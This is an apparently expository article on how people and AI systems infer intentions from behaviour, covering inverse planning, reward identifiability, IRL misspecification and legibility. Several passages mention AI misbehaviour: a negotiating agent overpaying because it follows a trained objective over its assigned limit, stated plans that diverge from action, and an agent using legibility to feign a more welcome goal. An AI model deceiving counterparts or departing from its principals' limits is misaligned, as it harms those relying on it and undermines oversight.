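# Inferring intentions from behaviour in human and AI coordination

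## What intention, behaviour and perception mean, and where the two gaps lie

Inferring an intention from behaviour means working out what someone is trying to do from what they visibly do. People rely on it most when they work together or bargain, because each side then chooses its next move based on what it thinks the other is trying to achieve. *Discerning intentions in dynamic human action* (2001), a review of research on this skill, starts from the observation that people watching others usually care little about the movements themselves and a great deal about the intentions behind them. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how humans make this inference. Computer scientists study it too, now that AI systems negotiate and share tasks with people.

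An invented example shows how the inference can go wrong. A man is selling his late father's sailing boat. His neighbour has found that such boats sell for about £3,500, and intends to pay more than that and save the seller any trouble. He says, "Four thousand, as she is, and I can have her gone by Saturday." The seller has never looked up prices. He thinks the offer is low and the neighbour is in a hurry, and he takes "as she is" as a remark on how his father kept the boat. He concludes that the neighbour hopes to profit from his father's death, and coldly refuses.

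The neighbour's intention was to overpay and to help. His behaviour was one sentence stating a price, a condition and a date. The seller's perception was of a low, hasty and disrespectful offer, from which he inferred greed. The chain runs from intention to behaviour to perception to inferred intention. It then starts again with the seller, whose cold refusal is behaviour that the neighbour will interpret, so each side in an interaction is both actor and observer.

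John Wallen, a social psychologist who ran communication workshops, drew almost the same chain in 1967. Chinmaya and Vargo's *Improving Communication* describes it as running from one person's private intentions, through their public actions, to a private effect on the other person. The first person encodes the intention in an action, and the second decodes it using a somewhat different code. Wallen called the mismatch between intention and effect the "interpersonal gap". Because this gap spans the whole chain, it doesn't show whether the neighbour spoke badly or the seller listened badly. Both happened here. The neighbour meant to offer more than the market price but didn't mention that price, and the seller heard an insult that wasn't in the sentence.

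### Intention, desire and instruction

An intention is a commitment to doing or bringing about something. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his theory as saying that a desire describes a state an agent may prefer, while an intention commits the agent to a course of action and filters the options it considers afterwards. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque shortened this to "choice with commitment" for computer science. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists as one consequence that agents need not intend the side effects they expect. An observer who infers intentions directly from results will therefore attribute too many.

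Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, asked how ordinary observers tell an intention from a desire, setting aside what intentions ultimately are. They found that observers rely on three things.

One difference between intentions and desires is their content, since people intend their own actions but can want anything. In a sample of newspaper and magazine sentences, what followed "intend", "plan" or "decide" referred to the agent in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for "want", "wish" and "hope". Students who filled the blank in "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight" chose a desire verb 94% of the time. Without the "you", 82% chose an intention verb. By this rule, the neighbour can intend to make a generous offer, but he can only want the seller to feel well treated.

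Observers also consider where an attitude comes in a person's reasoning, which tends to start from desires and end in intentions. When a sentence about a large charity donation followed a reason for making it, 97% of students picked an intention verb, compared with 43% when the same words opened a deliberation.

The remaining criterion is commitment, which seems to come in degrees. Given a sentence about a woman moving to Europe, 84% of students chose an intention verb if she had already given notice, 41% if she would move "next year", and 15% if the move was a childhood dream. The students were choosing verbs on an English questionnaire, so their answers are evidence of how people use the concept, but not of how well they would predict who moves.

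Observers can't see commitment directly, so they infer it from signs. Malle and Knobe list early investments, forgone alternatives and openness to sanctions, as when someone risks their credibility by announcing a plan in public. These signs are much better evidence of how firm an intention is than of the motive behind it. A cash deposit, for example, would have given the seller good reason to think the neighbour was serious, but no reason to think the neighbour was kind.

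An instruction to a machine is different from an intention. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems and reserves the word "intent" for the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. An intent in this sense "is therefore not itself an intention", and it may express a passing desire. It can also be incomplete in ways that call for different responses. Suppose a user tells a system to find a boat for under £5,000 but doesn't specify a colour. The user may accept any colour, or may want blue and have forgotten to mention it. Or the user may not have thought about colour but would reject orange on sight, in which case there is not yet a preferred colour to infer. Similarly, bargainers who have not settled on their lowest acceptable price do not yet have one for anyone to infer.

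Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2026), in *The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics*, note that robotics has no accepted definition of human intention and often equates it with a specific task goal. A robot that recognises which cup a person is reaching for has recognised an intention only in this narrow sense.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Reaching for a cup and making a generous offer are both intentional, but an onlooker could learn more from watching one than the other. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention is a plan that a person can form well in advance. It leaves many details open and serves to keep the eventual action consistent with the person's reasons. A proximal intention starts the action and fits the plan to the situation as the person perceives it. A motor intention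 sets the grip, force and path of the movement and corrects them as the person moves, mostly outside awareness. The neighbour forms a distal intention on Tuesday, when he decides to make a good offer, and a proximal intention at the gate on Thursday, when he decides to speak. Motor intentions then control his breath and tongue. Each level gives rise to the next and remains active alongside it, although routine actions can skip the upper levels.

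Pacherie argues that proximal intentions do not wholly control motor intentions. She cites an experiment in which people pointed at a green target under instructions to follow it if it jumped and to stop if it changed colour. When it did both at once, within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, their hands went to the new position instead of stopping. She counts such adjustments as intentions despite their speed because they represent a goal and the means to it, aim to change the world, and cause what they represent.

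Observers do better at some of these levels than at others, as one would expect, because movements reveal more about some intentions than others. People grasp a cup differently when they mean to drink from it than when they mean to turn it upside down, so the grasp carries information about the next step, and only a few next steps are possible. A distal intention is compatible with a huge range of movements and may not be carried out for weeks. For example, people can shake hands on a deal in the same way whether they intend to honour it or to cheat. Accurately guessing what a hand will do next is therefore weak evidence that anyone can tell a generous bargainer from a greedy one.

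### The two gaps

The intention-behaviour gap, an established term in psychology, is the difference between what an actor intended and what the actor did. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) treat intentions as instructions people give themselves and report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. Most of that literature concerns people who intend to exercise or take their medicine but don't. In bargaining, the term must also cover cases such as an offer with a missing digit or a kind thought expressed in a curt sentence.

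The behaviour-perception gap is the difference between what an actor did and what an observer takes the actor to have done or meant. The term is a convenient label for findings that psychologists study under several other names. These include the illusion of transparency, an actor's overestimate of how well others can read his or her thoughts and aims, and correspondence bias, the habit of explaining behaviour by someone's character when the situation explains it. The title of Newton's (1990) Stanford dissertation, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, describes the problem. An observer can misperceive the act, or can perceive it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. The seller made the second mistake. He heard "four thousand" correctly, so a recording of the conversation, which would have corrected a mishearing, would not have corrected his inference.

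The two gaps need to be told apart because they have different remedies. If the problem was the neighbour's sentence, he could have explained his figure. But if the seller would have heard greed in anything a buyer said, better wording would have helped very little.

### Measuring how well an observer does

Any measure of how well an observer infers intentions needs a ground truth, an independent record of the real intention, which is hard to get. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, which must be compared with chance to be meaningful. With two equally common intentions, chance is 50%, so an observer who scores 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. If 80% of offers are honest, an observer who always answers "honest" scores 80% without distinguishing honest offers from dishonest ones.

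For intentions that vary by degree, researchers use correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Correlation does not detect a constant error. If every observer rates every bargainer exactly two points less generous than the bargainer meant to be, the correlation is still 1, even though every rating is too low.

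Calibration is how closely an observer's confidence matches how often they are right. An observer who is 90% sure of each of a hundred judgements should be right about ninety times; one who is right only sixty times is overconfident by thirty percentage points. An observer can be well calibrated without any skill, like a person who guesses coin tosses and claims to be 50% sure each time. Still, poor calibration may do more damage in a negotiation than poor accuracy, because someone who is sure they saw an insult has no reason to ask whether it was one.

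### How the gaps compound

Suppose that intention correlates 0.5 with behaviour, and behaviour 0.5 with perception. Measure all three on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and write I, B and P for them:

B = 0.5 × I + error

P = 0.5 × B + a further error

If the further error is unrelated to the intention, so that perception depends on intention only through behaviour, the correlation between I and P is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each step alone preserves a quarter of the variance, and the two together preserve about 6% (0.25² = 0.0625). If the quantities are normally distributed, an actor whose intention was friendlier than average also comes across as friendlier than average 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 58% of the time at 0.25, compared with 50% by chance. If perceiving the act and inferring the intention are separate steps, each also with a correlation of 0.5, the overall correlation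 drops to 0.125 and the share of variance preserved to under 2%.

The 0.5s are illustrative, although the first is close to the average that Sheeran and Webb report. The assumption that perception depends on intention only through behaviour is more doubtful than the numbers. Observers often have other evidence of the intention, such as the actor's history, what the actor stands to gain, or an explanation from a mutual friend. If perception also responds to intention directly, with a weight of 0.3 on the same scale, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.55. So 0.25 fits someone who has seen a stranger act once much better than it fits old colleagues.

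Errors in the two steps can cancel, so overall accuracy can be higher than the product of the two steps' accuracies. Suppose there are two possible intentions, friendly and hostile. The actor carries out the real one 80% of the time, the observer reads the behaviour correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The observer then names the right intention in 68% of cases. Both steps work in 64% of cases, and the two errors cancel in another 4%. A flawless actor with an observer who is right 68% of the time would produce the same score, so nobody could tell from the score alone which gap caused the errors.

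### What can count as the intention of an AI agent

Whether AI systems have intentions in the full sense is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts any internal picture of how the world is as a belief, and any internal picture of how it should become, or any ranking of possible outcomes, as a desire. On those definitions, it finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. Zhang and Varshney go further in *Conceptualizing Agency*. They argue, based on their reading of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that intentional action depends on a mutual giving of reasons in which an AI system cannot take part.

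We can measure the two gaps without settling this question, but we need something definite to compare with the action and with the observer's guess. There are three main candidates. Suppose a firm buys parts using a language model agent, an AI system built on a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. The firm instructs the agent to pay at most £50 a unit and keep the supplier friendly, which is the *assigned goal*. In training, the developers rewarded closed deals, so closing deals is the *trained objective*. Before its first message, the agent writes "open at 35, settle near 45" in its reasoning text, which is the *stated plan*. It then agrees to pay £52 a unit.

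The agent failed at its assigned goal and departed from its stated plan, but it did exactly what its trained objective required. The size of an AI agent's intention-behaviour gap is undefined until someone specifies which of these three counts as the intention. The same is true of the error made by a supplier who concludes that this buyer wants a deal at any price, because he is wrong about what the firm wants but may be right about what the agent was trained to do.

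All three measures of an AI system's intention are imperfect. The assigned goal is what someone else intends, and that person may have left parts of it unspecified. The trained objective is what developers rewarded, but a system can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. A stated plan is closest in form to a human intention, but it may not be what causes the system's actions.

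Intention can also be defined through an agent's choices. Ward and colleagues formally define it for machine-learning systems in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing its decision. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the test as whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. If the buying agent were guaranteed a deal, and holding out for £45 would then serve it just as well as agreeing to £52, it agreed to £52 in order to close. The paper calls the definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic", and it follows from the definition that an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence. Researchers can rerun software under altered conditions, which nobody can do with a neighbour. The supplier, who sees only one run of the buying agent, cannot do it either.

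The signs of commitment people rely on with each other may also be less reliable for software. A person shows commitment by giving up other offers, but software that bargains with fifty suppliers at once gives up little by staying in any one conversation.

When a language model only converses, even the line between behaviour and talk is unclear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers of animals can start from a short list of likely drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but no such list exists for language models. It is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but if the model takes no actions, it is not obvious which assertion to treat as its real belief. The paper suggests studying agents that act, because their actions can contradict their words, as when the buying agent promises £45 and pays £52.

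## Theory: what an action can and cannot reveal about its purpose

An action is evidence about a goal only to the extent that people with other goals would have acted differently. A generous neighbour and a greedy one might both have offered £4,000 for the boat, so the seller could not tell from the offer alone which kind of neighbour he had. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this idea into a formula for working out how far an observer should change his mind after seeing an action, and what he has to assume first.

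### Inverse planning

Planning runs from a goal to an action: someone who wants coffee works out where the kitchen is and walks there. Inverse planning runs the other way. The observer takes each goal the actor might have, works out what a roughly rational person with that goal would do, and favours the goals that make the observed actions likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the calculation:

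P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave this goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with this goal would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies these two probabilities for each candidate goal, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. Each scaled product is that goal's posterior, P(goal | actions).

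To fill in P(actions | goal), the observer needs a model of how people act on their goals. A common choice is:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is how well the actor can expect to do after taking it. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the actor picks the better action. An actor with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best action. At values in between, actors make mistakes, but the more value a mistake loses, the less often they make it.

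Suppose a colleague gets up from her desk and turns left at the end of the corridor. She wants either coffee or the printer. Turning left is worth 1 more than turning right if she wants coffee, and 1 less if she wants the printer. With a β of 1, she turns left 73% of the time when she wants coffee and 27% of the time when she wants the printer. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the posterior for coffee is 0.73. Other assumptions give other answers:

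| Prior for coffee | β | Left turns seen | Posterior for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

Each left turn multiplies the odds that the goal is coffee rather than the printer by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

An observer who knows that she prints invoices on Fridays might start with a prior of only 0.2 that she wants coffee. Her left turn is evidence for coffee, but he should still think she is more likely to be going to the printer. Two observers with different priors can therefore see the same action accurately, reason about it correctly and disagree about its purpose. The last row of the table assumes three independent choices in pursuit of the same goal. If cleaners have closed the right-hand corridor all morning, she had to turn left each time, so even three left turns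 are no evidence of what she wanted.

The answer also depends on which goals the observer considers. Suppose she might also just be stretching her legs, in which case she would turn left half the time. If all three explanations start out equally likely and β is 1, the posterior for coffee is only 0.49 after one left turn, and it takes three left turns in total to get back to 0.73.

In *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013) distinguish detecting that a sequence of actions has some goal from predicting which goal it has, and they use efficiency as the sign of a goal. They build on a 1995 experiment in which Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-old children an adult handling unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that came apart. Children who saw the adult try and fail three times to pull it apart later did it themselves about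 as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. Children who saw the adult handle the toy without trying to pull it apart did so less often. The children evidently did not need to see a result to infer a goal, so an observer who looks only at results will miss intentions that failed.

Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka consider only goals of reaching some end state. They leave out goals of maintaining a condition, such as following a person at a fixed distance. A firm that wants its buying agent to keep a supplier friendly has a maintenance goal, which the agent cannot complete at any single moment in the negotiation.

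A negotiator's goals are often also about the other person's goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent helps or hinders another. This inference requires more knowledge, because an observer can't tell whether holding a door is kind without some idea of whether the other person wanted to go through it.

### Agreement with other observers

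Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Whenever an animation paused, the participants rated how likely each goal was.

The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a short cut to one of the goals. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants rated another goal nearly twice as likely, even at a point where the dot's latest moves fitted both goals equally well. They were apparently reasoning about how the dot would have moved if it had a different goal, which is the core of inverse planning.

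Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the formula with the participants' average ratings. A version in which the dot could change its goal along the way correlated 0.97 with the ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a crude rule that used only the dot's latest move correlated 0.96. The crude rule and the full calculation gave similar answers for most of the animations, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for the full calculation. The mazes with gaps are better evidence because the two gave different answers there.

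In a second experiment, another 16 people saw each whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal version of the model correlated 0.95 with their answers and the fixed-goal version 0.57. In a third, 23 people saw dots make detours and predicted their routes from a new starting point. A version that allowed for an intermediate stop correlated best with their predictions, at 0.96, while the fixed-goal version correlated at −0.03. So people seem to use inverse planning flexibly, assuming different kinds of goals in different situations.

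These correlations measure how well each version matched what participants believed, not whether the participants were right. The dots had no intentions; the experimenters drew their paths. Under this scoring, a formula that perfectly predicted the seller's reaction to the £4,000 offer would output "greed", and its score would be perfect whether or not the buyer was greedy.

The fitted values of β likewise describe the observers. The best version had a β of 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest one reason may be that they told the second group scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. Those participants may therefore have expected more erratic behaviour and drawn weaker conclusions from each move.

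### What no amount of watching can settle

Even an observer who could watch forever might be unable to single out one goal, a problem called identifiability. It arises in the coffee example because β and the strength of a preference enter the formula only as a product. If the colleague turns left at this junction 95% of the time, she could equally have a mild preference for left and follow it very reliably (a difference in value of 1 and a β of 3) or have a strong preference and follow it carelessly (a difference of 3 and a β of 1).

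A negotiator who nearly always chooses the offer with earlier delivery may care a great deal about delivery, or may care only a little but choose attentively. Mistaking one for the other can cost the other side money. Comparing choices helps somewhat if the observer can assume that attentiveness, β, stays the same from one choice to the next. If someone chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time and coffee over water 95% of the time, the second preference is about three times as strong as the first, but the observer still doesn't know the absolute strength of either.

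Opposite preferences can also give the same product. A colleague who wants the printer but always does what is worst for her own goal turns left as reliably as a perfectly rational colleague who wants coffee. In the formula, a negative β multiplied by a reversed preference gives the same positive number as before.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an actor by a reward function, which gives a number for how much the actor values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the actor's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any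 reward function. This is true even if the observer already knows what the actor would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since perverse colleagues seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. On this measure, three useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

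- The actor wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The actor wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- The actor wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always acts against her own wishes.

A programmer could write any of these useless explanations by copying out the behaviour and adding a few lines. A sensible explanation has to contain more, which might include how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for something and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the useless explanations. It also doesn't separate the sensible explanation from a version that reverses both the planner and the reward function, because the reversal takes only two minus signs.

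The results hold only for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly, because a program's length depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are complex, and they support this with evidence about human biases but do not prove it. The mirror-image result does not depend on that conjecture.

Milder versions of this puzzle are common in practice. The buying agent described earlier agreed to pay £52 a unit when its firm had set a limit of £50. The supplier could conclude that the agent wanted a deal at almost any price, or that it wanted a low price and haggled badly. The agreement fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If the firm installs a more capable model, an agent that wanted a low price will stop overpaying, while one that wanted a deal may just reach one faster.

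### When the observer's model of the actor is wrong

An observer who knows the planner can infer much more. Computer scientists study this case as inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) describe what remains uncertain when the algorithm has unlimited data. They draw on earlier work by Skalse and other colleagues, which covers actors who follow the exponential rule above with a known β.

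One thing the observer cannot learn about such an actor is whether she gets her rewards along the way or at the end. She may enjoy each step towards the kitchen and dislike each step back by a matching amount, or she may care only about the coffee. In symbols, for a move from state s to state s′, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour if

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much less the actor values later rewards. The added terms cancel along the way, so every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same total.

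An observer cannot learn from behaviour how an actor values outcomes that never happen. An agent whose payment software blocks every unauthorised transfer may behave the same whether or not it would welcome such a transfer. While the block stays in place, this uncertainty matters little, because the purposes that fit the agent's behaviour all rank the possible ways of behaving in the same order. It may matter a great deal if someone removes the block, so a clean record under tight controls is poor evidence of what an agent would do without them.

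In practice the observer's model of the planner is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much this affects the inferred reward function in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order. They call a model robust to a particular mistake if the inferred reward function is always within a chosen distance of the true one. They conclude that inference is highly sensitive to misspecification, and that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

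Suppose the colleague very slightly prefers left and turns left 51% of the time. If she preferred right equally slightly, she would turn left 49% of the time. The preferences are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1, but the behaviour differs by only two percentage points, so a tiny habit missing from the model could reverse the inference.

Confusing two such weak preferences matters when an assistant always acts on the one it inferred, because the assistant will send her the wrong way every time. The mistake is trivial for someone who only wants to know how much she cares about coffee.

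An algorithm that assumes a β of 3 when the true value is 1 will infer that every preference is a third of its real strength, but will still rank them correctly. The same mistake makes an observer overconfident if he has fixed the strengths in advance. After one left turn, he is 95% sure that the goal is coffee when he should be 73% sure, though coffee would be his best guess either way.

Habits are more dangerous because repetition makes them look like strong evidence, so an observer can grow more confident without becoming more accurate. Suppose the colleague always turns left because she likes to walk past the windows, whatever her goal. After ten left turns, an observer who assumes a β of 1 and the same goal every time will put the odds of coffee at about 22,000 to 1, even though none of the turns was evidence of her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise warn that repeated mistakes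 mislead an observer who assumes that mistakes are random.

An observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. A buyer who offers £4,000 because her bank will lend her no more looks stingy to a seller who assumes that she could have offered £5,000. The seller's mistake is an example of correspondence bias. Skalse and Abate report that Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes about available actions in inverse reinforcement learning and found that they can be catastrophic in some cases.

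### Narrowing the possibilities

People nevertheless work out what their colleagues want many times a day, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. In the coffee example, such an assumption lets everyone in the office ignore the perverse colleague.

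Shared assumptions can explain why observers agree about someone's intentions, but they don't guarantee that the observers are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Assumptions that work for people also may not carry over to an AI agent. An observer can usually assume that a person who keeps conceding money would rather have kept it, but can't assume the same of an agent whose developers rewarded it for closing deals.

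Seeing someone act in different situations helps in another way, because it can rule out some explanations. If the left-hand corridor is closed and the colleague takes the long way round to the kitchen, habit no longer explains her route, but wanting coffee still does. Participants in the third experiment by Baker and colleagues reasoned this way. They became surer that a dot was stopping somewhere deliberately when it passed through the same point from different starting places, and when the stop took it further out of its way.

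Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, which shows that an observer can resolve the uncertainty that comes from having seen too few situations by watching an actor in a full range of environments. The result assumes that the actor always chooses optimally. Varying the environment would not expose a perfectly perverse actor, because she is perverse in all of them. For less extreme actors, varied situations can at least show which mistakes are consistent and which disappear when the stakes rise. An observer could test an AI agent this way by rerunning it with a different price limit or a different counterpart.

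The observer can also ask. If the colleague says "coffee" 95% of the time when she is going for coffee and 5% of the time when she isn't, hearing it multiplies the odds that she is by 19, almost as much as seeing three left turns. Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because speech is behaviour too and a perverse colleague could answer falsely. Asking therefore helps only an observer who already assumes that people mostly answer truthfully.

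A message reveals more about a person's intention when someone with a different intention would have had some reason not to send it. In a negotiation, generous and greedy buyers both say "this is a fair price", so hearing it barely changes the odds that a buyer is generous.

### Legibility

The actor can make the observer's task easier. Legibility is the property of an action that lets an observer tell its goal early and correctly. In terms of the formula, a legible actor chooses actions that make P(goal | actions) high for her real goal as soon as possible. A simple score is the weighted average of that probability over the course of the action, with more weight on the earlier moments:

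legibility = Σ wₜ × P(real goal | actions up to time t) ÷ Σ wₜ

where the weights wₜ get smaller as t increases.

In their work on how robots should move around people, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability. A predictable action is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect, so P(actions | goal) is high. A legible action helps an observer who doesn't yet know the goal to infer it. Efficiency depends on how much time or effort the action takes, not on any observer.

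The corridor example illustrates all three. Before reaching the junction, the colleague may walk down the middle or along the left-hand wall. If she wants coffee, the wall route takes 0.2 more effort than the middle because she has to step around a plant. If she wants the printer, it takes 2.2 more because she will have to cross back. With even priors and a β of 1, an observer who sees her keep to the wall should assign coffee a probability of 0.82. If she walks down the middle, he should assign it only 0.38, because she would be even more likely to take that route if she wanted the printer.

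Suppose she then turns left, and the turn is as informative as before. The posterior for coffee rises to 0.92 if she walked along the wall and to 0.62 if she walked down the middle. The legibility scores are 0.85 for the wall and 0.46 for the middle when the moment before the turn has twice the weight of the moment after it.

The middle route is more efficient by 0.2. It is also more predictable, because someone who knew she wanted coffee would expect her to take it 55% of the time. The wall route is more legible than its efficiency or predictability would suggest. Efficient routes are usually predictable when observers expect people to be efficient, but a long route can be predictable too, for example if she walks past the windows every morning.

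Legibility works here because someone with the other goal would give up much more by keeping to the wall. Similarly, in a negotiation, a buyer who wants a long relationship with a supplier can agree to a trial period that would be a nuisance for anyone planning to buy once and leave. An AI agent could look for such concessions by calculating how much an agent with a less welcome goal would give up by making each offer. It could also use this calculation to mislead, by finding the way to look like an agent with a more welcome goal that requires giving up the least. So a legible action is most trustworthy when an agent with a different goal would have to give up a lot to imitate it.

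The score depends on what the observer assumes and knows. If he doesn't know that the kitchen is on the left, he can't infer from someone walking along the wall that they are going there.

### Models of how one is seen

To be legible on purpose, an actor therefore has to estimate what the observer currently believes. *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that does this, the PublicSelf model. In the paper's motivating example, a robot moves away from an apple while a colleague holding a pear says, "Hey, you can get this." The robot can understand the remark only if it realises that the colleague thinks it wants a pear, whether or not it does.

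In the PublicSelf model, an actor uses inverse planning to estimate what intention an observer will infer from the actor's behaviour. The model keeps this separate from the actor's actual intention. If the two differ, the actor has reason to think that the observer has misread the intention, and can treat the observer's advice with caution. How the actor interprets a remark also depends on whether the observer wants to help or hinder, which the model takes as given. An actor who doesn't consider how the behaviour looks to the observer is prone to the illusion of transparency.

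Fukuchi and colleagues tested the model with a simulated agent that looked for either apples or pears in a field. Eleven students watched recordings from a viewpoint that covered only the centre of the field, and estimated frame by frame which fruit the agent wanted. When the agent headed straight for a fruit, the model's predictions of the students' estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with their actual estimates. When the agent first approached one fruit and then turned away, the correlation fell to 0.46.

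The test had only eleven students, and the analysis excluded two of them because they inferred the agent's intention from its starting point, which the instructions had said was random. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of how people interpret movement, but real observers make such inferences too, and an actor that wants to predict how observers will interpret its behaviour has to account for them. The correlations also pool many frames from the same nine people, so they rest on less evidence than the same number of independent data points would provide.

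The model did worst when the agent behaved erratically. Some students said they found it hard to choose between apples and pears at those moments, and they may have begun to doubt that the agent wanted either. Others concluded that the agent had failed to notice a pear. The model allowed for neither reaction, because observers in the model always attribute one of two goals to the agent, and a fixed rule updates the agent's apparent beliefs.

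In one recording, the agent left the observer's view while heading for something on the right, and the model gave apple and pear a 50% chance each. Three students thought a pear was more likely because they could see an apple in the middle of the field. There were only two of each fruit, so the unseen part was more likely to contain pears. The agent had never seen that apple, so even a better account of how the students reasoned would not have helped it predict their answer. Negotiators have the same difficulty because neither side usually knows what else the other has seen or heard. A buyer's low offer may look like an insult to a supplier who received a higher one that morning, and the buyer can't foresee this unless the supplier mentions the higher offer.

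## Follow-up studies: how often people and language models do what they say they intend

Researchers can also ask people what they intend and check later what they did. Psychologists have run hundreds of these follow-up studies, mostly to find out why people fail to exercise or study as much as they planned. The studies also show how well an observer who knew people's exact intentions could predict their actions.

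In a typical study, a researcher asks people to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they intend to exercise three times a week. A month later, she asks how often they exercised or checks the gym's records. The rating serves as an imperfect ground truth for the intention. People may exaggerate, and being asked can change what they do. When Williams, Block and Fitzsimons (2006) asked students about their intentions to exercise, the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%.

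### The size of the gap

Paschal Sheeran's *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002) pooled ten earlier meta-analyses, each combining the results of many studies, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour. Intentions therefore account for 28% of the variance in behaviour, as McDermott (2016) notes. *Unveiling the Multidimensional Nature of the Intention–Behavior Gap* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.53 from earlier reviews, or 23% to 28% of the variance.

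Sheeran also sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. The people mainly responsible for the gap were "inclined abstainers", who intend to act and don't. Far fewer act without having intended to. These invented figures for 100 people show the pattern:

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 27 | 23 |
| Did not intend to act | 3 | 47 |

The correlation in this table is 0.52, close to Sheeran's average, even though only 54% of those who intended to act did so. Studies of real behaviour have found similar percentages. Jekauc and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Feil and colleagues in which 52.4% of people who intended to do a certain amount of physical activity did it, and Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions overall.

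Counting only successes and failures makes some failures look worse than they are. Someone who planned 150 minutes of exercise and did 120 counts as a failure, although she did 80% of what she intended. Jekauc and colleagues prefer to subtract what each person did from what they intended on each occasion, which gives the size and direction of the difference.

None of these figures shows that intentions cause behaviour. People who have exercised for years tend to intend to exercise and to do it, but they might do it out of habit, without thinking about it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Compared with the untreated groups, the treatments raised average intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and average behaviour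 by 0.36. If the scores are normally distributed, the average treated person scored higher than 75% of the untreated group on intention, but higher than only 64% on behaviour.

So intentions seem to matter, but when they change, behaviour changes considerably less. The effect of 0.36 may also be an overestimate for some kinds of behaviour, since Jekauc and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis by Rhodes and Dickau that found an effect of only 0.15. McDermott identified techniques that strengthened intentions without affecting behaviour.

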